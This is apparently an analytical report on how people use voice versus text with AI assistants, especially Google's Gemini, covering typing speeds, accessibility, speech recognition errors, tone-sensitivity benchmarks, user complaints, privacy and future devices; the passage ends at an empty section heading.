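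Some office workers at technology companies have almost given up their keyboards. They dictate long instructions to software agents, so speaking can save them a lot of time, but their colleagues have to listen. Il Post repeats an investor's remark to The Wall Street Journal that visiting an AI company now resembles walking into an upmarket call centre. Companies already sell remedies for the noise, including earphones that can pick up a whisper and a mask that covers the speaker's mouth, which suggests that it annoys even people who are enthusiastic about AI.

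Even a quiet or considerate speaker can reveal confidential information. Participants in *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026) worried about speaking commands in public, though they were exploring only diagrams of networks. Someone on a train who wants to ask about a rash or a debt has much more reason to type.

People may also prefer to type about private subjects even when nobody can overhear them. In a series of online experiments, *Text vs. Voice* (Iglesias and Packard, 2023) found that people preferred to disclose information to human agents by voice and to AI agents by text, which they saw as the natural medium for a machine. The experiments took place before chatbots could hold spoken conversations as fluently as they do now. If the preference came from the idea that machines communicate in text, it may have weakened among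 people who talk to Gemini every day, though they still risk being overheard in public.

### Who has the most to gain from speaking?

Google has published little about which groups speak to Gemini, apart from its figures for India and Southeast Asia. Research on typing, reading and listening indicates who would save the most effort by speaking, but they may not be the people who speak most.

Older people type more slowly. Palin and colleagues measured 39.6 words a minute among people aged 10 to 19 and 26.3 among those aged 50 to 59. At those speeds, a 60-word request would take a teenager about 91 seconds to type and someone in their fifties about 137, so the older person has more to gain from speaking. But we can't infer from this that older people make up more of Gemini's voice users, because teenagers may be more willing to try a new feature. The study also excluded people over 61, who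 might benefit most.

**Disability.** Speech can help people whose tremor, dyslexia or other impairment makes typing difficult. For blind people, the advantage depends on whether they are asking a question or getting the answer. Many use a screen reader, software that reads on-screen text aloud, at very high speeds. Bragg and colleagues tested 453 people on short passages of synthetic speech. The fastest speech they could understand averaged 334 words a minute for the 143 participants with visual impairments and 297 for sighted participants.

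A screen reader at 334 words a minute would read the 300-word answer in 54 seconds, less than half the time Gemini would take at 150. An experienced screen reader user might therefore dictate a question to Gemini but use their own software to listen to the written answer. In the study, visually impaired participants under 45 were typically the fastest listeners and those over 45 were the slowest, probably because many of the older ones had started using screen readers later in life. The passages were very short, so a comfortable speed for a long answer is probably lower.

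People who can't read well may need to speak their prompts and hear Gemini's replies. Listening at 150 words a minute is slower than reading only for people who read faster than that, and Brysbaert found lower reading rates among older adults and people reading in a second language. The typing studies provide very little evidence about people with limited literacy, because every participant had to read and copy sentences. Voice could matter more to this group than to any other, because without it they may not use Gemini at all.

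**Language.** Whether speaking is easier depends a lot on which language a person uses. In Palin and colleagues' study, native English speakers typed English at 37.8 words a minute, compared with 25.6 for people who never normally typed in it. Even so, some non-native speakers prefer typing, which lets them check their words. Of the students' comments that Riegel and colleagues examined, 17 gave not being a native English speaker as a reason to prefer text, and 15 of those expressed concern about whether the software would recognize their accent.

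Fluency in a native language can make speaking easier than typing, according to one participant in the network diagram study. The keyboard also matters. Ruan and colleagues tested Mandarin speakers who typed by spelling words in the Latin alphabet and then picking the right Chinese characters. These speakers made and corrected far more mistakes when typing (an error rate of 17.7%) than when speaking (6.7%), while the difference for English speakers was small. Similar trouble with keyboards may help explain why more than 40% of people using Gemini in Indian languages relied on voice in 2024.

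### How do spoken requests differ from typed ones?

Spoken requests tend to be longer than typed ones, though perhaps by less than the difference in speed would suggest. On the three main problems in Riegel and colleagues' study, unedited spoken requests averaged 221, 206 and 273 characters, and typed ones 183, 193 and 227, so the spoken ones were 7% to 21% longer. The students were all describing the same small tasks, which left little room for extra detail.

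The extra words didn't help. On the first problem, unedited spoken requests produced working code at the first attempt 35% of the time, compared with 52% for typed ones. On the second, the figures were 38% and 58%. On the third, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Students who corrected the transcript before sending it did not do significantly worse than those who typed, but there were at most 35 of them on any problem. Students also chose whether to speak or type, so those who spoke may have differed from those who typed in other ways.

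People who dictate longer texts seem to produce much more material. *Rambler in the Wild* (2025) is a diary study of a writing tool that shares its name with Google's later Gboard feature. Its participants wrote more productively by speaking and found speech useful for expressing emotion, but they then needed a language model to pick out their points, join related ones and polish the wording. One participant in the network diagram study said that texting "forces me to say less of what I want".

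There is less evidence about tone. Rory Sutherland, an advertising executive quoted in Il Post, thinks speech could make people more polite online, because polite words take less time to speak at 150 words a minute than to type at 40. He offers no data, and a request to set a timer doesn't need to be polite. *The State of Speech in HCI* reviews older experiments in which people used more pronouns when speaking to a system than when typing to it. An assistant therefore has to identify what "it" refers to in spoken requests such as "Can you move it to Friday?"

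Spoken requests also contain hesitations and changes of direction, while typed ones contain typos. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) simulated both to see how they affected five language models on six benchmarks. It advises makers of dictation tools to remove as few hesitations as possible and not to restructure what the user said. This conflicts with the heavy tidying that helped the diary writers, but their text was often meant for human readers, whereas a request to Gemini only has to make sense to a model. The simulation used a language model to imitate speech, so the advice still needs testing on recordings of real people.

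## What goes wrong when people talk to an assistant?

People who switched from Google Assistant to Gemini mainly complain that it fails at simple commands, such as calling a contact or setting a timer. Other failures are harder to notice. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents than others, and voice models often respond only to the words, even when the speaker's tone should change the response. People may also be recorded without meaning to, or come to rely on the assistant for company.

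### Mishearing the words

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. A rate of 5% means about one mistake in 20 words. One mistake may do no harm in a long question, but in "call Joan" it can lead the assistant to call the wrong person.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), the best-known study of unequal error rates, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, or about seven mistakes in a 20-word request compared with four. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the errors came more from pronunciation than vocabulary.

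Those systems are now very old, but later software also had trouble with accents. In *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues recorded video calls between friends with many different accents. The best speech recognition model they tested got 19.7% of the words wrong, compared with 2.7% on recordings of Americans reading aloud. Part of that difference must arise because casual conversation is harder to transcribe than reading. But the models also did worse with Jamaican, Indonesian, Nigerian and Kenyan speakers than with others on the same kind of call.

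Age also affects how accurately speech is recognized. *Kid-Whisper* (Attia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a medium-sized version of OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 13.2% on recordings of children, which fell to 8.6% after extra training on children's speech. This suggests that much of the gap between accents and age groups comes from the training data, so companies can narrow it by collecting more varied recordings. The error rates above predate Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and may be much higher than what Gemini users experience now.

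Noise is a problem for everyone. Google has worked on it for home speakers, and *Gemini for Home is now better at hearing you in noisy rooms* (Oberoi, 2026) reported an improvement at the end of September.

Speech recognition can add words that nobody said, and this can be worse than getting a word wrong because the transcript still reads well. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper contained whole invented phrases or sentences. This happened more often with speakers who have aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses. People who dictate can catch such errors by reading the transcript before they send it, but in a live conversation a strange answer may be the only sign.

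### Are answers to spoken questions worse?

Voice systems were much worse than text models in 2025, at least on hard questions. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on problems of similar difficulty. On competition mathematics, a leading text model got 74.8% right and its voice counterpart got 6.1%. Across all five subject areas, the best text models averaged 54% and the best voice systems 11.3%.

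Mishearing can't explain most of a gap that large. A voice system has to start talking within a second or two, while a text model can spend much longer working through a problem. Lin and colleagues also tried a system in which one model reasoned and another spoke. It did better than the ordinary voice systems but still fell well short of text.

By late 2026 both Google and OpenAI were using versions of that approach. Their newest voice models score high on reasoning tests, so the old figures probably exaggerate the current gap. But those scores don't compare speech and text on the same hard questions, so some gap may remain. It would matter little to someone asking for a recipe, but more to a student checking a proof.

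### Ignoring how people sound

A native audio model receives the speaker's tone as well as the words, but it may not use the tone. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, September 2026) tested whether voice systems change their decisions when the same words sound different. Its benchmark, VoxParity, has 183 scenarios from 14 kinds of work, including banking, healthcare and emergency calls. The system plays a telephone agent and chooses an action from a menu. Almost every scenario has two or more recordings of the caller saying the same words, but a change in the voice or background changes the correct action.

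In one scenario, a caller has run out of inhaler medicine and asks for a refill. If the caller is gasping between words, the agent should pass the call to a clinician. None of the 28 systems did so, and 25 processed the refill. In another scenario, a customer agrees to have a utility disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The agent should put the disconnection on hold, but none of the systems did, and 20 scheduled it.

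Mangla also ran a speech pipeline whose language model received only a transcript, which shows how well a system can do from the words alone. About 20 volunteers made the same choices in a browser game. The scores below are for the 206 recordings in which a sound or tone of voice mattered. Some acceptable actions earned partial credit.

| System | Score out of 100 | Scenarios handled correctly in every version | Routine request carried out when the caller needed protection |
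|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 native-audio Live | 47 | 23% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 27 | 8% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 40 | 8% | 48% |
| OpenAI gpt-realtime-2.1 | 38 | 9% | 57% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Omni | 56 | 28% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57 | 35% | 38% |
| Pipeline that used only the words | 34 | 5% | 58% |
| Volunteers | 61 | 30% | 18% |

Qwen3.8-Omni was the best model from outside Google, tied with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the first measure. But both, like Gemini 3.7 Flash, received each recording as a complete file. Among systems built for live conversation, the oldest Gemini model came first, and OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1 was the best from another company.

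The newer Gemini Live models did worse than the older one, each for a different reason. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live identified the sounds well when asked about them, but often took no action. Gemini 3.8 Live nearly always acted, but too often followed only the words of the request.

A high score doesn't prove that a system uses tone, because it can guess some correct actions from the words alone. Mangla therefore compared each system's choices when it heard a call with its choices when it read the transcript, and checked whether the difference was larger than the pipeline's. Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 passed. Gemini 2.5 native-audio Live was the only one of seven live systems to pass. The two newer Gemini Live models showed small gains that may have been due to chance.

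#### Why do systems ignore what they hear?

For the four best systems, the main difficulty was deciding what to do. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would add only 4 points to their scores, while perfect decisions would add 28. These systems followed the words alone 6% of the time when they recognized panic, gasping or grief, but 52% of the time when they recognized a quieter state, such as confusion, resignation or sarcasm.

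Two smaller studies support this explanation. Mangla describes an earlier one by Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, in which four live voice systems followed the caller's words in three scenarios and ignored the distress, fear or sarcasm, although three of the systems could reliably identify it. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two replies to a recorded remark. Each of the 189 remarks came in two emotional versions, and the right reply depended on the emotion.

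When four Gemini models heard only one version, they chose the correct reply 52% to 55% of the time, barely better than chance. When they heard both versions and had to match each to its reply, they got 74% to 84% right. So the models could often tell the emotions apart but didn't use the difference when they heard one version alone. The task wasn't easy for people either, since individual listeners scored between 62% and 100%. The models were judging replies instead of holding a conversation, and all were older than those in the Gemini app by late 2026.

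Clear instructions help a lot. On emotional calls where the scenario hadn't stated the relevant rule, Gemini 3.7 Flash acted correctly 40% of the time. When Mangla added the rule and a written description of the caller's voice, this rose to 83%. The description came from the instructions used to create the recording. A real assistant would have to produce its own, and Gemini 3.7 Flash tended to understate what it heard. A bank could write rules for its telephone agent, but people talking to Gemini at home won't, so Google would have to decide when a shaky voice should change the answer.

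Reacting more to tone would also have a drawback. The volunteers protected callers better than the systems did, but they also took protective action on 21% of ordinary calls, compared with 12% for the systems. Someone whose voice always sounds slurred or breathless might soon tire of an assistant that kept asking if they needed help.

There are several reasons not to apply the VoxParity scores directly to the Gemini app:

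- Nearly all the recordings used the same synthetic voice. Gemini 3.7 Flash's advantage over the pipeline also appeared with human recordings, but the only speaker was Mangla.
- The volunteers knew that the voice mattered but didn't see the written rules that many scenarios gave the systems, so the comparison with people is rough.
- Mangla could not test Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, the version that apparently powered the app that month, because of platform errors. Gemini 4 Live came out later.

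The results are still fairly strong evidence that a model that can hear tone won't necessarily act on it. All 28 systems, from 11 companies, more often carried out a routine request when the caller needed protection than overreacted when the caller didn't.

### Commands that Google Assistant handled better

Complaints about Gemini as a replacement for Google Assistant were common before Google made the switch compulsory. On 6 August 2026, TechRadar's *'This will be my last Pixel'* described Reddit comments on Assistant's coming removal as almost universally negative. Commenters mainly objected that Gemini was bad at simple tasks, and some threatened to stop buying Android phones.

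The complaints became more specific once Assistant had gone. *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'* (Sharma, 2026) collected examples from a Reddit discussion in October. One person said Gemini often claimed a contact didn't exist, or called a local business with a similar name instead. Another had mainly used Assistant for kitchen timers and now asked a partner with an iPhone to set them. In cars, commands could freeze for a minute or two and then fail. Some users disliked explanations and apologies when they had asked for something simple.

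A model that can answer graduate-level science questions can still struggle to set an alarm, probably because the two tasks need different things. A system designed around common commands can link "set a timer" to one fixed action. A language model has to interpret the request, choose the right tool and fill in the details, which takes time and creates more chances for error, though it can also handle unusual wording that the older kind of system would reject. Hawkins (2026), in *Android Auto's Gemini Switch Leaves Drivers Frustrated*, similarly argues that Gemini's skill with complicated questions doesn't always help with the short requests people make in a car.

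Google's *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant* says that simple requests may sometimes take longer than they did with Google Assistant. It also says that people were more successful with Gemini in side-by-side tests because Gemini understands natural language better. Google gives no figures and doesn't say which tasks it tested. If the tests included many loosely worded requests, Gemini could do better overall and still be worse at the few commands a person uses every day.

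#### How many people are unhappy?

Nobody has published a representative survey. The largest count comes from a reader poll by the technology site Android Authority, reported by Walker (2026), in *Survey shows dropping Assistant for Gemini was one of Google's biggest blunders*. It received more than 1,300 votes:

| Answer | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Gemini is a downgrade | 42% |
| It is a mixed bag | 20.9% |
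| It is good at AI tasks but struggles with basic commands | 16.3% |
| It is an improvement | 13% |
| Have not used it as an assistant | 7.8% |

In a second reader poll with more than 1,200 votes, over 60% of voters said that Gemini had got worse in recent months (Walker, 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*). The question covered Gemini in general, including its use as a chatbot.

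Both polls probably exaggerate the dissatisfaction. Readers of an Android news site are unusually interested in their phones, and those with a complaint have more reason to vote. The first poll also appeared in an article about complaints. But the same few problems with calls, timers and navigation come up repeatedly, so they shouldn't be dismissed as a general dislike of change. The 63% figure can't measure satisfaction, because someone who asks three times for an alarm and then sets it by hand is still a voice user.

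#### What has Google fixed?

Most of the documented fixes are for Gemini for Home, the version on speakers and smart displays. *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google addressed problems with setting alarms and adding items to lists in early September. The same update let people combine a music command with a household one in a single request. In November, timers, alarms and broadcast messages became faster, according to *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026).

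A second November update finished speeding up common commands for lights and thermostats. It also fixed two irritating bugs, according to *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026). Gemini sometimes lost track of which lights it had just turned off when someone asked for them back on, and it wrongly said that nothing was playing when asked to stop the music.

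Some owners noticed an improvement. *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) describes a Reddit user who had put off the upgrade, expecting it to be horrible, but was impressed by how quickly Gemini controlled the lights. A few favourable posts are no stronger evidence than a few hostile ones, but they suggest that Google can make a language model quick enough for household commands.

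None of these updates was for phones. Lights at home responding faster is not evidence that the problems people reported with contacts and Android Auto were fixed, though they may have been fixed separately.

### Recordings and privacy

An assistant that waits for a wake phrase will sometimes start by mistake and may pick up a private conversation, which rarely happens with typed chat. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated in October, states that if a sound or touch starts Gemini by accident and it responds, Google treats what it picked up like any other request and may use it to improve its services, depending on the user's settings.

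Google's privacy notice says it collects recordings and transcripts of Gemini Live conversations, along with any video or screen the user shares. Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read a portion of users' chats to judge Gemini's answers and suggest better ones. Google says it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to those companies, but this doesn't remove names the user says aloud.

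How long Google keeps a chat depends mainly on a setting called Keep activity:

| Situation | How long Google keeps the chat |
|---|---|
| Keep activity is on | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Keep activity is off, or the chat is temporary | 72 hours, unless the user sends feedback |
| A human has reviewed the chat | Up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity |

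Turning off the Keep activity setting stops Google from using future chats to improve its AI models, unless the user submits feedback. Google can still have people review chats to protect users, the public or the company. For people covered by EU or UK data protection law, Google says it relies on their consent to use audio and Live recordings to improve its services, and that they can withdraw that consent.

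These controls address many of the concerns reasonably well, and most of the same rules apply to typed chats. They work less well for other people in the room. A visitor whose voice is picked up in a Live conversation can't change the owner's settings and may not know that Gemini is listening. Google tells users to get permission before recording others, which leaves the problem to the user.

#### The Google Assistant settlement

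In January 2026, Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a class action over alleged accidental recordings by Google Assistant. According to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026), users said that Assistant had mistaken ordinary speech for its wake phrase and recorded private conversations, and that this led to targeted advertising. Google denied wrongdoing. Apple had agreed to a similar $95 million settlement in December 2024.

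The agreement also covered people whose recordings went to an outside company for review (Bloomberg Law, *Google Agrees to Pay $68 Million Over Device Recordings Suit*, 2026). A judge had given final approval by October. Rijo's *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (2026) reports that lawyers will receive $22.7 million and 1.49 million claimants will get between $2 and $56 each.

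The settlement was about Assistant, not Gemini, and it doesn't establish that the accusations were true. One of the main complaints in the lawsuit was that conversations were used to show people ads, and Google says it does not use Gemini chats this way. But Gemini uses the same wake phrase as Assistant, so it has the same risk of false activations. Anyone worried about this can turn off "Hey Google" and tap the microphone instead, but they lose the hands-free use that makes voice most helpful.

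### Do people become more attached to a voice?

The main experiment comparing voice with text found no evidence that voice causes a lasting increase in how much people rely on an assistant, though a warm, quick voice could plausibly do so. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also varied whether people talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

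Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as finding it hard to stop. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice users were at first less lonely and less dependent than text users. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice.

A later version of the paper, however, reported no significant effects from the type of voice, the use of text or the topic of conversation. The clearest pattern was that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had worse results on all four measures, whichever version of the chatbot they used.

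That pattern doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers assigned the voice at random but let people decide how long to talk, and people who were already lonely may well have talked for longer. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than going without.

In a related OpenAI study of ordinary ChatGPT use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional content and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges, so an average across all users could hide serious dependence in a few of them.

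The experiment's results are reassuring about a few minutes of voice use a day over a month. They are much weaker evidence about someone who talks to an assistant for hours, or for years. The voices have also improved a great deal since these early 2025 results, which may not hold for a voice that replies in under half a second and has the user's own regional accent.

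## What does voice use suggest about the future of consumer AI interfaces?

The evidence so far best fits a future in which people mix speech, typing, cameras and screens, partly because that prediction rules out very little. Two bolder predictions are that speech will become the main interface, with screens secondary, and that people will need to ask for less because AI agents will work in the background. Google's 63% figure is not evidence for any one of these predictions over the others, since all three are compatible with most users speaking to Gemini at least once a month.

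### Who expects what?

OpenAI comes closest to the view that speech will be the main way people use AI. In July 2026, Axios described the company's new voice models as a bet that voice will become AI's primary interface, and OpenAI is also planning a speaker with no screen. The case for speech is that it's several times faster than typing on a phone, leaves the hands free and doesn't require literacy. If an assistant could understand nearly everything and reply briefly, people might stop taking out their phones for small tasks. But "primary interface" was Axios's phrase, and planning a speaker doesn't show that OpenAI expects screens to matter less everywhere.

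Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who later announced the voice figures, called writing prompts "old fashioned" in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Google Labs is Pushing the Frontier of AI Applications*. He was then running Google Labs, the company's group for experimental products. He predicted that people would look back in disbelief at typing whole paragraphs into little boxes. He thought engineers would keep writing long prompts, while most people would give the model a document, a picture, a video or their voice.

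Each kind of input has different strengths. Someone with a broken boiler can photograph the error code, say what happened before it appeared, and type the serial number. But Woodward was arguing against long typed prompts, so the idea that people will combine several inputs in one task goes a little further than his argument.

**Background agents.** The best example of this view also comes from Google. When it introduced its Spark agent in May 2026, Google described a shift from an assistant that answers questions to "an active partner" that does work for the user. For example, Spark can check each month's credit card statement for new or hidden subscription fees, so the user doesn't have to remember to ask. The idea that people would talk to Gemini less is an inference from what Spark does, not a prediction Google made. I found no one outside Google who makes the argument in this form.

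Google can pursue both mixed input and background agents without contradiction. A user might explain a task aloud while sharing a screen, then hear nothing until Spark has finished it.

### What did people do with smart speakers?

Smart speakers were a large trial of speech-first interfaces. Amazon, Google and Apple put them in many homes, and by most accounts owners settled into a few habits, such as playing music, setting timers, controlling lights and asking simple questions.

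Google's recent work on its speakers fits that account. The updates to Gemini for Home in the autumn of 2026 mostly dealt with alarms, timers, lists, music, lights and thermostats, presumably because owners use those commands often. This is indirect evidence, since Google may also have started with whatever was easiest to fix. Records of what a representative group of households asked their speakers would be much better evidence.

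People may have kept to so few uses because they stopped making unusual requests after older assistants failed at several. If that is the reason, speaker owners who now have Gemini should gradually start asking for a wider range of things.

The other possible reason is that speech is a poor way to receive many kinds of answer. People don't need to read anything when they ask for music, a timer or the lights, but a comparison of six flights is hard to follow by ear, however capable the assistant is. Companies that make speakers now also sell versions with screens, which suggests that they see the lack of a screen as a limitation.

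Google could find out which reason matters more by comparing homes that have moved to Gemini with homes that still use Google Assistant on similar speakers. It could measure the share of requests in each group that go beyond music, timers and household devices. Owners who choose to upgrade are probably more adventurous, so Google would also need to look at what the same households asked before they switched.

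### Google's designs: speak, then look

In most of Google's recent designs, people speak and then look at the result. The May 2026 redesign let Gemini answer with more visuals, including interactive timelines, narrated videos and moving graphics, which Google presented as an alternative to "a wall of text". Someone listening through earbuds would miss most of what makes these answers useful.

Google has also added speech to its office apps. Yulie Kwon Kim, a Google vice president, announced the launch of Gmail Live, Docs Live and Keep Live on 3 September in *Use your voice to get more done in Gmail, Docs, and Keep* (Kim, 2026). (This is not the Kim who tested whether voice systems speak up during practical tasks.) The Mac app had gained a voice tool in July.

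| Product | What the user says | What comes back | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail Live | A question about the inbox | A spoken answer | Subscribers to Google AI Plus, Pro or Ultra |
| Docs Live | Ideas for a document | A structured draft | Subscribers to Pro or Ultra |
| Keep Live | Loose thoughts | Organized notes and lists | Subscribers to Plus, Pro or Ultra |
| Gemini for Mac | Dictation, or an instruction about something on the screen | Text or a picture at the cursor | All users of the Mac app, in English |

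Gmail Live, unlike Keep Live and Docs Live, is mainly for listening. Android Authority's *Your favorite Google apps are getting a massive Gemini Live-like upgrade* (2026) gives the example of a parent who asks what is happening at a son's school and hears that he has a show-and-tell and needs a family photo, an answer short enough to remember. Keep Live can turn one rambling speech about a present, the shopping and a room that needs painting into three separate notes to read later. Docs Live can pull details from the user's email and files, with permission, but it produces a document that the user will presumably want to read and correct.

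The Mac tool can combine the most kinds of input in a single task. By default it only takes dictation, but users who turn on another setting can highlight files and tell Gemini what to do with them. Friedman and Zhou (2026), in *Gemini for macOS adds new natural language capabilities*, suggest selecting a dog's veterinary records and asking for a summary in an email to the kennel. The owner would select the files with a mouse, which would be faster than describing them aloud, then give the instruction by voice, read the draft and perhaps fix a date on the keyboard.

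These products show what Google expects people to want, which is weaker evidence than what people do. Three of the four also require a paid plan, so even heavy use of them would reveal little about the Gemini app's billion users. In the 2024 experiment with a virtual agent, people preferred typing to speaking when the agent replied in text.

Google's usage data offer somewhat better support for mixed input. One in five Gemini Live interactions involve a camera or shared screen. Google's figures for six Southeast Asian countries imply that over 30% of prompts there included photos or video, at least three times the share that used only speech. But people also seem to have typed most of their prompts without adding anything else, which doesn't fit well with the idea that typing will soon disappear.

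### What happened when children shared a screen and talked?

A classroom study shows how mixed input can go wrong even when the conversation sounds fluent. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026), fifth- and sixth-graders at a German school worked on tasks in Scratch, a programming tool in which children build games and animations by snapping together coloured blocks. The students shared their Scratch window with Gemini and talked to it through a headset.

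Screen sharing seemed a promising way to help children who get stuck in Scratch, because they often can't name the block causing trouble and some skip written hints. In an earlier study that Jacobs and colleagues describe, 10 of 18 children using a text chatbot for Scratch wished it could see their screen.

#### How the study worked

The researchers first tested the tutor without children. One of them put 24 typical mistakes into Scratch projects and discussed each with Gemini, using a studio microphone in a quiet room. Gemini made enough errors that the team reconsidered whether to use it in class. They went ahead, but set a time limit, kept a teacher in the room and showed the children a video warning that the tutor could be wrong.

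The lessons took place in December 2025, after each class had completed six introductory Scratch lessons. Six children at a time worked for about 45 minutes. The researchers analysed recordings of 23 children aged 9 to 13, leaving out one child who talked to Gemini only about unrelated topics. The tutor was a Gemini 2.5 native audio model that was instructed to help without giving away the solution. It ran in Google AI Studio, a website for developers. The Gemini app has since moved to several newer models.

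#### What they found

The researchers rated 98.4% of the Gemini tutor's task-related remarks as clearly intelligible, but only 63.8% as fully correct and 53.2% as helpful. When one child reported that the program hadn't worked at all, the tutor replied, "Wonderful! Now we have programmed the square."

| Measure | Researcher alone | Children in class |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an existing mistake, as a share of remarks concerning mistakes | 15.7% | 61.5% |
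| Gave an incorrect instruction | 7.3% | 19.7% |
| Helpful overall | 76.6% | 53.2% |

The 61.5% figure slightly understates how often Gemini missed real mistakes, because the 603 remarks include 48 in which it pointed out a mistake that didn't exist. When there was a real mistake to find, Gemini missed it in 371 of 555 remarks, or 67%. The share of the children's separate mistakes that it missed may be different, since it could overlook the same one several times in a row.

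The children said little. Their typical prompt was 6 words long, compared with 34 for the tutor's remarks, and their most common prompt was "yes". About 91% of what they said to Gemini about the tasks was a response to something it had just said, and only 4% was a new question. They interrupted it 220 times, and asked it 54 times to wait or let them work alone.

Sharing a screen should allow shorter replies, because a child can say "it's not there" without explaining what or where. But the model then depends heavily on interpreting the screen correctly. The researcher in the quiet room described each mistake in words, which may be why Gemini did so much better there. Jacobs and colleagues couldn't tell whether the errors in class came from the images, the children's speech or something else.

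The voice may also have made bad advice harder to spot. Of the 23 children, 17 found it friendly and patient, and 9 trusted its answers to always be correct despite the warning video. Only 7 reported noticing that it sometimes made mistakes or talked nonsense. But the study had no group that typed, so it can't show that the voice caused this trust.

#### What it means for mixed input

The study doesn't test which interface children prefer, because they had to speak to the tutor. It involved one school and an older model, and the researcher who ran the sessions also taught the classes and rated most of the remarks. Even so, the results give good reason not to assume that adding a screen to a conversation makes the answers reliable. Jacobs and colleagues recommend giving the tutor direct access to the Scratch project, so it doesn't have to work out from pictures which blocks fit together.

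In another study they describe, university students liked that a Gemini model could always see their work, but wanted time to put their questions into words and a button to press when they were ready to speak. To mix inputs well, a product may therefore need to spend less time listening.

### Glasses, earbuds and OpenAI's speaker

#### Smart glasses

Smart glasses are the clearest commercial success among new devices that people control largely by voice, but the market is still small. The research firm Omdia estimates that companies shipped 4.2 million pairs of AI glasses in the first half of 2026, 127% more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). Meta shipped 3.4 million of them. The total equals about 0.4% of the number of people who use the Gemini app each month.

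Most of these glasses have no display. Horne (2026), in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, reports an estimate from another firm, Counterpoint Research, that such models made up 96% of shipments. Their wearers have to hear answers or look at their phones, which seems to favour the speech-first view. But Horne notes that these models are cheaper and more mature than glasses with displays, so buyers may have chosen them for reasons other than the lack of a screen. Shipments of augmented-reality glasses, which have displays, grew even faster, by 449%, though from a very low base.

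Counterpoint estimated that shipments of AI glasses as a whole grew 263%, more than double Omdia's growth rate. If 4.2 million were shipped, as Omdia estimated, the previous year's total would be about 1.9 million using Omdia's growth rate and 1.2 million using Counterpoint's. The firms probably count different products, so it would be unwise to put much weight on the exact rate.

Neither estimate measures how much owners talk to the assistant. Someone who uses the glasses only to film bike rides and listen to music counts the same as someone who talks to Meta AI all day. To support the speech-first view, Meta would have to report how many owners still ask the assistant questions months after buying the glasses, and what they ask.

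Sales growth for the Meta glasses also seems to have slowed. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban glasses with Meta, had €486 million in revenue from wearables in the third quarter of 2026, up 20% from a year earlier after adjusting for exchange rates. That figure, about 6.5% of the company's total, includes devices for people with hearing loss. KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report from October, says sales of the Meta glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year. It also says Google was due to launch Gemini glasses by the end of 2026.

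Privacy rules could hold back glasses with cameras in particular. In October the European Data Protection Board recommended noticeable signals when glasses are recording, and Norway's government said it would propose a temporary ban in places such as schools, beaches and museums. Australia's government has proposed limits in federal workplaces. Meta is adding an audio-only model with no camera, according to Engage's *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026). That might reassure people nearby, although a microphone can record them too, and the wearer couldn't ask about what is in view.

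#### Earbuds

Earbuds are probably much more common than smart glasses, and many can already reach an assistant through the phone. But earbud sales would be even weaker evidence of voice use than glasses sales, because people mainly buy earbuds for music and calls. Earbuds could still seriously rival devices made specially for AI. Lovejoy (2026), in *OpenAI's hardware device may compete with AirPods Ultra*, predicted that OpenAI's first device would lose out to earbuds that Apple had yet to release. One advantage of earbuds is that people already have a reason to wear them, so they don't need to be persuaded to buy a device just to talk to an assistant.

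#### OpenAI's planned device

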